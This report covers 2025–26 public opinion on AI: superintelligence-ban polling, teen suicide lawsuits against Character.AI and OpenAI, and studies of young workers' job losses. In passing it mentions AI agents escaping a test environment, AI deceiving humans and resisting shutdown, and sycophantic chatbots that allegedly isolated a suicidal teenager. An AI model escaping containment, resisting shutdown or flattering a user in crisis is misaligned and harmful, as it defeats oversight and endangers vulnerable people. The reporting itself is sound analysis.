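More than 800 public figures had signed the statement at launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. Anyone could then sign online, and the count passed 15,000 the same day. It soon passed 50,000 and had reached almost 65,000 by about the end of October, when the Future of Life Institute sent its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. A later list of open letters on the institute's website, which includes one from 24 March 2026, shows 134,015 signatures. The institute checks email addresses and filters out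 duplicates, but at least 5,000 signatures came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### Compared with the statements of 2023

The March 2023 pause letter asked companies to pause, for at least six months, work they were already doing. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition that would not have immediately interrupted their work but could last for decades. The 2025 statement also drew about four times as many signatures as the pause letter, which had over 33,700 according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

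The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 named a danger but proposed no policy, which made it easy for the heads of three frontier companies to sign. For a chief executive, signing the 2025 statement would have meant asking governments to forbid their own company's stated goal. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting any of them to sign. The institute's newsletter doesn't list any of them among the prominent signers, though it does mention researchers from their companies.

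Mowshowitz places the new text between the other two. He declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at the time that it existed. He now considers that a mistake, because opponents spent years using the letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI.

### The poll behind the 64%

The institute released the statement with a poll. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports online interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled humans across many tasks, and one of "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They rated possible benefits and risks of each. They also gave their view on how its development should proceed:

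| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The widely reported 64% combines the first two rows for superhuman AI. Only the 34% in the second row chose an option close to the statement Hinton and Bannon signed, and even that option didn't mention public buy-in. The 30% in the first row wanted a stricter rule.

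Tegmark's summary, quoted in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025), was looser: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That figure counts everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", including the 11% or so who would let companies build superhuman AI in the normal course of business. The remaining 5% appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) as the share who support the status quo.

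The descriptions mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". But respondents also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, which is an alarming and disputed claim. And few people will reject waiting until something is safe when the option doesn't mention the possible downsides of waiting.

Some respondents may simply have agreed with whatever they read. Among people who scored low on a quiz about what AI can already do, 39% supported unrestricted development, although heavily regulated development had the most support in this group. Of the high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned, compared with 49% of the low scorers. The institute took this as a sign that knowledge makes people want stronger safeguards. But the quiz included AI's ability to deceive humans and to act to prevent its own shutdown, so it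 partly measured who had been following AI safety news, and people who called themselves advanced or expert were more relaxed.

The poll is also weak evidence that people worry more about extinction than about other dangers. 66% rated potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 65% said the same about replacing human decision-making and about concentrating power in whoever builds the technology.

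### What other pollsters found

An independent pollster had already found much the same thing. This matters because a sponsor that wants a ban has reason to ask questions that make one look popular. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults, conducted from 30 July to 4 August 2025 with no outside sponsor. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". 67% were in favor, though crediting the idea to experts probably raised support.

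Two later polls had sponsors or authors with a stake in the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 about the substance of the statement, including public support. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

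| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–Aug. 2025 | Pause AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Bryson Gillette, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | No superhuman AI until confirmed safe, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, Feb. 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 69% | 9% |
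| Data for Progress, Sept. 2026 | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% | 25% |

Support was steady at about two-thirds, while opposition ranged from 9% to 25%. Opposition was highest when the question was about an actual bill, though even then 63% of Republicans were in favor.

People prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, 80% of respondents would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Both polls concerned AI in general, so they don't contradict the support for banning superintelligence, but they suggest that many people who favor a ban still want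 better AI.

### The objections

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a global body able to prevent this would have essentially unchecked power. Few of the statement's signers would therefore be happy to sign a policy that put it into practice. Scott Alexander, one of the AI 2027 team, replied that people can declare a shared aim before working out the plans. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labor without first defining "child" or "labor".

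Ball answered that child labor is much easier to police, and he had a point. An inspector can see a child at a loom, but nobody can tell by looking at a data center whether the model being trained there will be superintelligent. The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted the following month avoided this problem by limiting computing power instead, though this would also prohibit some harmless systems.

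Ball also objected to the safety condition. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for a permanent ban, but he didn't see how research could proceed under a ban that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, another signer, who assumed the condition was there to please people like Ball. Researchers could collect some evidence from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike their critics, doubted that it would carry over to a superintelligence. Anyone who shares that doubt should expect the ban to last a very long time. Ball and Tegmark later debated the issue on *Doom Debates*, a program hosted by Shapira.

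Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that if Western countries stopped developing superintelligence, China would gain a monopoly, while North Korea, Iran and criminal gangs would continue in secret. The claim about gangs is the least convincing, since the largest training runs need tens of thousands of expensive chips. Competition from China is a serious objection to the United States stopping alone, but the statement doesn't call for that. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed it, argued that neither country wins by building something it can't control, and that the two had already agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command.

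Critics such as Meredith Whittaker had long argued that talk of machine takeover distracts from the power AI companies hold today. BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that governments concentrate on privacy, bias and misinformation and have no coherent plan for superintelligence. The two camps have since moved closer together. In March 2026 Whittaker endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a broader text with many of the same signers. Alongside it, the institute polled principles ranging from protecting children from manipulative chatbots to prohibiting superintelligence.

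### Did it change minds?

The statement mostly reflected concern that already existed. Verasight had found two-thirds support for a pause nearly three months earlier, and in a 2023 poll 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development down. Bryson Gillette finished interviewing 17 days before the release, so the statement can't have affected its 64% figure. The 69% figure from February isn't evidence of a rise, because the institute had changed both the question and the population surveyed. In YouGov's series, the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society was almost the same in April 2026 as in August 2025.

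The signatures are not evidence that the statement raised public concern. Even if all 134,015 had come from American adults, they would be about one in 2,000 of that group, and most people who sign a statement already agree with it. Far more people saw the coverage, which ran from Fox to *The Guardian*, but no pollster measured opinion just before and just after it.

The statement aims, according to its preamble, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* used almost the same words in 2023. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. A member of Congress who privately worries about superintelligence may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, and a list that includes both Bannon and Rice makes that silence less likely. Tegmark hoped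 to stigmatize the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in.

The Sanders–Casar proposal of September 2026 went further than the statement, since its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. By then AI agents had escaped from a company's test environment and AI researchers were publicly warning of extinction, so the statement deserves only a small part of the credit for the proposal. The same month, heads of state issued a joint call for control of frontier models. Brakel, the institute's policy director, responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) with a more immediate demand, that companies at once limit their use of AI to build better AI.

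## Teenage suicides linked to chatbots and the safety of children

When the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he complained about AI that grooms children. Two lawsuits had helped make that danger familiar by then. In each of them, parents blamed a chatbot for the suicide of a teenage son. No court has ruled on whether a chatbot caused either death, so the parents' accounts of what the chatbots did are allegations, except where a company has conceded a point. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. In Britain, Samaritans answer on 116 123.)

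### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for creating and talking to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. Many people use them as companion chatbots, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that he had sexualized conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

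Google was a defendant because Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots there. They left in 2021 after Google refused to release one, and Google hired them back in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a license to some of Character.AI's technology. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app.

Character.AI's main defense was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words just as it protects a novel or a film. Its lawyers argued that a ruling against the company could have a chilling effect on the whole industry. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News reported. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Legal Newsline, but let most of the case go ahead, including claims against Google.

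Conway's ruling let a family try to prove that a chatbot was a defective product, but it was narrower than it sounds. Conway accepted that users have a right to receive the chatbots' words and that the company could defend that right on their behalf, the Free Speech Center noted. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman called this reasoning odd and pointed out that Conway had rejected the speech defense only "at this stage".

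On 7 January 2026, before a jury had heard Garcia's case, the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants settled four other cases as well. The companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

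### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, first used ChatGPT for homework. He died by suicide in April 2025, and on 26 August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that in December 2024 he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and that it only sometimes responded with crisis resources, as Fortune (2025) reported. They also say OpenAI already had software that cuts off users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

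By the family's count, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. This comparison proves less than it seems to, because ChatGPT writes longer messages than most teenagers do, and a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. The family also reports that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. That figure is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation continued.

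OpenAI answered in November that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Metz reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and replied that Raine had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

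Both sides are quoting from the same transcripts. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and said it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

The case is still open. In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco combined it with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' request were about deaths, two of them of teenagers aged 16 and 17 and three of adults aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible,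 according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

More lawsuits have followed. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal (2026) reported that Soelberg's estate says ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In October the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in San Francisco. He told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of good character was bound to suffer.

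### How a chatbot could make a crisis worse

The families describe harm that builds up over weeks or months, starting with the chatbot's tendency to agree. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like being agreed with, so chatbots learn to tell users what they want to hear. This is called sycophancy. It does little damage when someone wants praise for a poem, but a person in despair may need the chatbot to disagree.

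In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a week-old update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, admitting that the update had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). Raine had died before the update came out, so his parents' complaint is about an earlier version of the model.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. A plausible reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so after hundreds of intimate messages it can produce a reply that fits the intimacy instead of one that breaks it.

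A chatbot seems more like a friend when it remembers earlier conversations, such as one about a fight with a parent. In written testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to companies keeping "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Yet a chatbot could apparently remember a teenager's hobbies without reliably acting on suicidal intent expressed in an earlier chat. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expressed such intent in one chat and then opened another.

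The last step is emotional dependence, in which the user confides in the chatbot instead of people. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from sharing his thoughts with his family and kept him talking with follow-up questions, according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised their lawyers. Each conversation could make the next one more likely and leave fewer people in a position to notice. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier in August that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

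### What research can say about cause

The evidence for the individual steps is fairly good, since OpenAI has conceded several of them. There is much less evidence that together they cause suicides, or of how often they do.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, published a study on the day the Raine lawsuit was filed. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots mostly handled the safest and most dangerous questions as clinicians would want, but were inconsistent on those in between. The study didn't test how chatbots respond after hundreds of messages, though, and its lead author, Ryan McBain, told Fortune (2025) that conversations which start out innocuous "can evolve in various directions".

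In a four-week trial of 981 adults, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). But participants chose how much to use it, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more. The study also included no children.

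Proving cause in a single death is even harder, because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. The worst messages don't prove his parents' case, and Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts don't clear OpenAI, since a person already at risk may be the one most affected by a bad reply. California juries usually ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which doesn't require it to be the only cause.

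### What 1.2 million users a week means

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first public estimate of how many users talk to ChatGPT about suicide. In a given week, around 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is

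0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people.

About 560,000 users (0.07%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Dawn's headline, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025), reported the first figure fairly but dropped the word "potential".

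The figure measures how many people bring a crisis to ChatGPT. It doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harms. A suicide hotline would have a far higher percentage, and nobody would conclude that hotlines cause suicide. Any group of 800 million people will include many who are suicidal: in 2023 about 3.7 million American adults, or 1.4%, made a suicide plan, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. (That figure covers a year and OpenAI's covers a week, so they can't show whether ChatGPT users are at higher risk than other people.)

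OpenAI warned that catching enough real cases means tolerating some false alarms. Suppose that 800,000 users were in danger in a given week and the system caught 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flagged just six in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 480,000 people, the total would be 1.2 million, and 40% of those would be false alarms. The count could also be too low, because some people in danger never say anything explicit.

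A better measure of harm would be how many of these conversations went badly. OpenAI reported that a recent update had cut undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it didn't report how common such replies were before the update. If 5% of the 1.2 million had been getting a bad reply, the update would have cut that from 60,000 people a week to 21,000. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so which replies count as bad is partly a matter of opinion. The company also didn't say how many of the 1.2 million were minors.

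### Meta's rules and the Senate hearing

On 14 August 2025, twelve days before the Raine lawsuit, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, but called those passages erroneous and said it had removed them after Reuters asked.

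On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested and limited their companion chatbots' effects on children. The agency was conducting a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. Five days later Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican.

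### Parental controls, age limits and new laws

OpenAI had already promised changes. In early September it announced that ChatGPT would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). Later that month it introduced controls that let parents restrict a teenager's use and receive an alert if the teenager may be in distress. These work only if the teenager agrees to link accounts, so they are least likely to reach one who is hiding something. In May 2026 OpenAI added a similar option for adults, who can choose a trusted person for ChatGPT to alert.

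Character.AI went further in October 2025, announcing that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and start checking ages. Lawyers for the families doubted that the company could enforce the ban and worried about how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers who depended on the chatbots.

In the same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to make it clear that the chatbot isn't human if a user could be misled. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to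 a ban on minors using chatbots.

In Congress, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. A separate bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin would let people sue over defective AI systems as they would over other defective products, which would settle part of what the Garcia case left open. Age verification is in theory the most effective of these measures, but it would require every adult to give up some privacy. Child-safety groups later became important allies of the states in the fight over whether Congress should block state AI laws.

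Some states sued under existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more state attorneys general filed suits accusing the company of making unfounded safety claims and collecting children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare the suits with those the states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

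### How many young people use AI companions?

A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which a smaller share, 33%, had used AI as a companion, though 68% had asked it for advice.

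The difference between the two surveys isn't evidence of a decline, because they cover different countries and ages, and "companion" can mean anything from a role-playing character to a homework helper that someone also chats with. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, which included younger children, nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

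In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this use could be either a cause or a result of loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few could have had only chatbots for friends. Because chatbots have so many users, however, even a small percentage can include a large number of children.

### Why the subject spread so quickly

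These cases had already happened, to identifiable boys whose parents could speak about them on television and in the Senate, while most warnings about AI describe something that might happen to everybody. People could be horrified by them without accepting a forecast or understanding how a model is trained. That may help explain why searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August and why risks to children performed strongly in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

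The public was also already familiar with this kind of complaint. For years parents had accused social media companies of designing products to keep children hooked, and the states now make much the same accusation about OpenAI's flattering, humanlike chatbots. Voters and politicians who had never thought about AI policy could transfer their anger at Meta and TikTok to chatbots.

Neither party had to take the opposing side on children's safety. Newsom is a Democrat, while seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October 2026 are Republicans. A politician could support AI companies on energy, chips and competition with China and still criticize them over children's safety.

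Attention to children's use of chatbots rose sharply, but there is little sign that general concern about AI also rose, since YouGov's figures barely moved after the Raine lawsuit. Many parents may have become more worried about their own children without changing their view of AI's effects on society.

### Does it show that developers can't control their models?

A chatbot that fails a suicidal teenager endangers that teenager and others in the same position. The deaths were therefore a separate issue from catastrophic risk, which involves threats to humanity's survival or its control over its future.

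Some people worried about catastrophe nevertheless see the failures as evidence for their concern. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and it had every reason to want that training to work. ChatGPT's tendency to drop its safeguards after several hundred messages came from its training, not from a rule anyone wrote, and OpenAI says it learned of the problem over time. If a company can't be sure how its chatbot will treat a child, it is hard to see how it could be sure about a system far more capable than its own engineers. The Decoder reported that one OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", a term researchers might also use for a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

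The families' lawyers argue instead that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer and chose not to. If software that ends conversations about copyrighted songs could also have ended Raine's, the problem was the company's priorities. Meta's rules fit the argument about control even less, because Meta's staff had put the permission in writing.

OpenAI also improved its models quickly once it measured the problem. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 92% for the October version. For suicide and self-harm, the share rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI therefore had real but incomplete control over its models' replies. About one in eleven replies in the difficult suicide and self-harm conversations still failed, and OpenAI had written both the standard and the test. In 2026, it still described recognizing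 risks that emerge gradually as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

The failures also differ in kind from the ones that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A sycophantic chatbot goes along with its user too readily, whereas the superintelligence they describe would pursue its own goals against everyone's wishes. The cases do support one premise of the argument for catastrophe, which is that training shapes a model's behavior only approximately and companies discover some of the gaps after release. The dispute is over whether a company would get the chance to fix a much more powerful system after its first serious failure, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

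The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 are much stronger evidence about control, and lawyers have since linked that subject to harm to children. The eight states cite both the incident and the harm to children in their suits, and Iowa's includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, is a plaintiff alongside Irreplaceable Education Fund in the November 2026 case seeking a California court order to stop the development of new frontier models.

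## Fear of job loss among young graduates

In 2025, warnings about AI and jobs were mostly about people leaving college and looking for work. In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The US rate was then a little over 4%, so even the lower figure would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work.

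Amodei thought this could happen in a booming economy, and described a possible future in which cancer is cured, output grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. He suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue companies earn whenever someone uses an AI model, with the proceeds redistributed, and admitted that this would be against his own financial interest. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting what his company's models could do.

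Axios also described how employers might first stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace existing staff with AI. The first two steps involve no layoffs but do the most harm to people who don't have a job yet.

Other executives had made similar remarks. In January, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI in 2025 that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. In May, Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn warned that AI was eroding entry-level jobs for junior programmers, paralegals and retail staff. A week after Amodei's interview, Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans* that two Anthropic researchers expected widespread automation of white-collar work within a few years.

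Layoffs made the warnings more believable, although few companies clearly blamed AI. Axios listed cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike citing AI as a reason. According to the news digest Briefly, Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026, during a push into AI, and said it was reducing bureaucracy.

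A company's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of their actual cause. Investors may prefer to hear that layoffs are due to AI rather than falling sales, and critics call this kind of excuse "AI washing". The French Treasury (DG Trésor) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the first layoffs attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but that employers sometimes cited AI to cover for other reasons. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI so that they don't anger their staff.

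### What the payroll records showed

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), published on 26 August, provided better evidence. It analyzed records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Its main sample covered 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25, at companies that had used ADP continuously since January 2021. The government's monthly household survey reaches only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young programmers or young receptionists separately.

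Brynjolfsson and his two co-authors, all Stanford economists, sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. They mainly used ratings from earlier researchers, who had asked GPT-4 which tasks in each occupation a language model could help with or take over, and had people check its answers. Software developers and customer service agents are highly exposed, while nursing aides are not. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, so a highly exposed worker's employer may not use AI at all.

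Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% among 22- to 25-year-olds but grew by over 9% among people aged 35 to 49. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its 2022 peak.

A slump at technology companies could produce this pattern without any help from AI, because those companies employ many young programmers. The economists therefore compared groups of jobs inside the same company. For each age group, they fitted an equation of this form:

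log(expected number of workers) = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + group-and-month effect

The first term allows for some companies always employing more programmers than others. The second accounts for anything that affects all of a company's young workers equally in a given month, such as a canceled contract. The third measures how much worse the exposed jobs did than the least exposed ones at the same company. By July 2025, this was a relative decline of 13% for workers aged 22 to 25. (The study's text also gives it as 12 log points, which converts to a decline of about 11%.) The differences for older workers were much smaller and could have been due to chance.

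This method can't control for a shock that hits the same occupations at every company. If every company had hired too many programmers in 2021, programmers would do worse than their colleagues everywhere, with or without AI.

### A relative decline in an imaginary hospital

Suppose a hospital employs 100 young clerks, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and 100 young nursing aides. Three years later it has 110 aides. If the clerks had kept pace, there would also be 110 of them. A 13% relative decline means there are 13% fewer than that:

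110 × 0.87 ≈ 96

The hospital has lost four clerks, not 13. If the number of aides had grown to 120, the same relative decline would leave the hospital with 104 clerks, more than it started with.

The measure can also exaggerate the damage. If five young people who would have become clerks become aides instead, leaving 95 clerks and 105 aides, the number of clerks falls about 10% relative to the number of aides. The hospital still employs as many young people as before, though those five may be unhappy about the change.

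### The gap reaches 19%

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised the study a year later with data up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

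By the new measure, the employment gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% in the 11 months after July 2025. The earlier 13% figure and the 16% in the November 2025 version came from comparisons within companies, so they cannot be compared directly with the 19%. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the within-company results still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the details of the analysis.

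The revision also found that the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people. Young workers had become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI. Base pay had hardly changed. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly ask Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to do a task for them, and were absent where people mostly use it as a helper. This pattern is the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump would not explain why the declines vary with how people use a chatbot.

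Two other results in the revision suggest a smaller effect. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from 18 points to nine after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The bigger problem is that between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's customers include too many large companies to represent the whole economy, so the 19% may not apply to young Americans in general.

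### Yale looks for a burning house

In autumn 2025, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution published more reassuring findings about the whole American job market. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed remarkably steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but this faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

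They wrote that their method might miss a small fire on the stove but would clearly detect a burning house. The Stanford figures show how small the fire could be. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, and those jobs fell by about 11%:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006

That is at most 0.6% of all jobs over three and a half years, which would barely show in the national mix of occupations. So the two studies are compatible. The Yale study rules out mass displacement by mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about a graduate's chance of finding a first job.

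### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argued that the Stanford team's diagnosis was flawed and suggested interest rates as one alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing becomes expensive, companies hire less, which affects people without jobs first. Google sells AI and has an interest in it not being blamed for unemployment, but the Stanford team took the suggestion seriously enough to test it and thank them. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. The adjustment relies on data from before 2020 that mostly reflect industries such as construction, so it may not work well for office jobs. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap continued to widen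 after rates had stabilized and then fallen.

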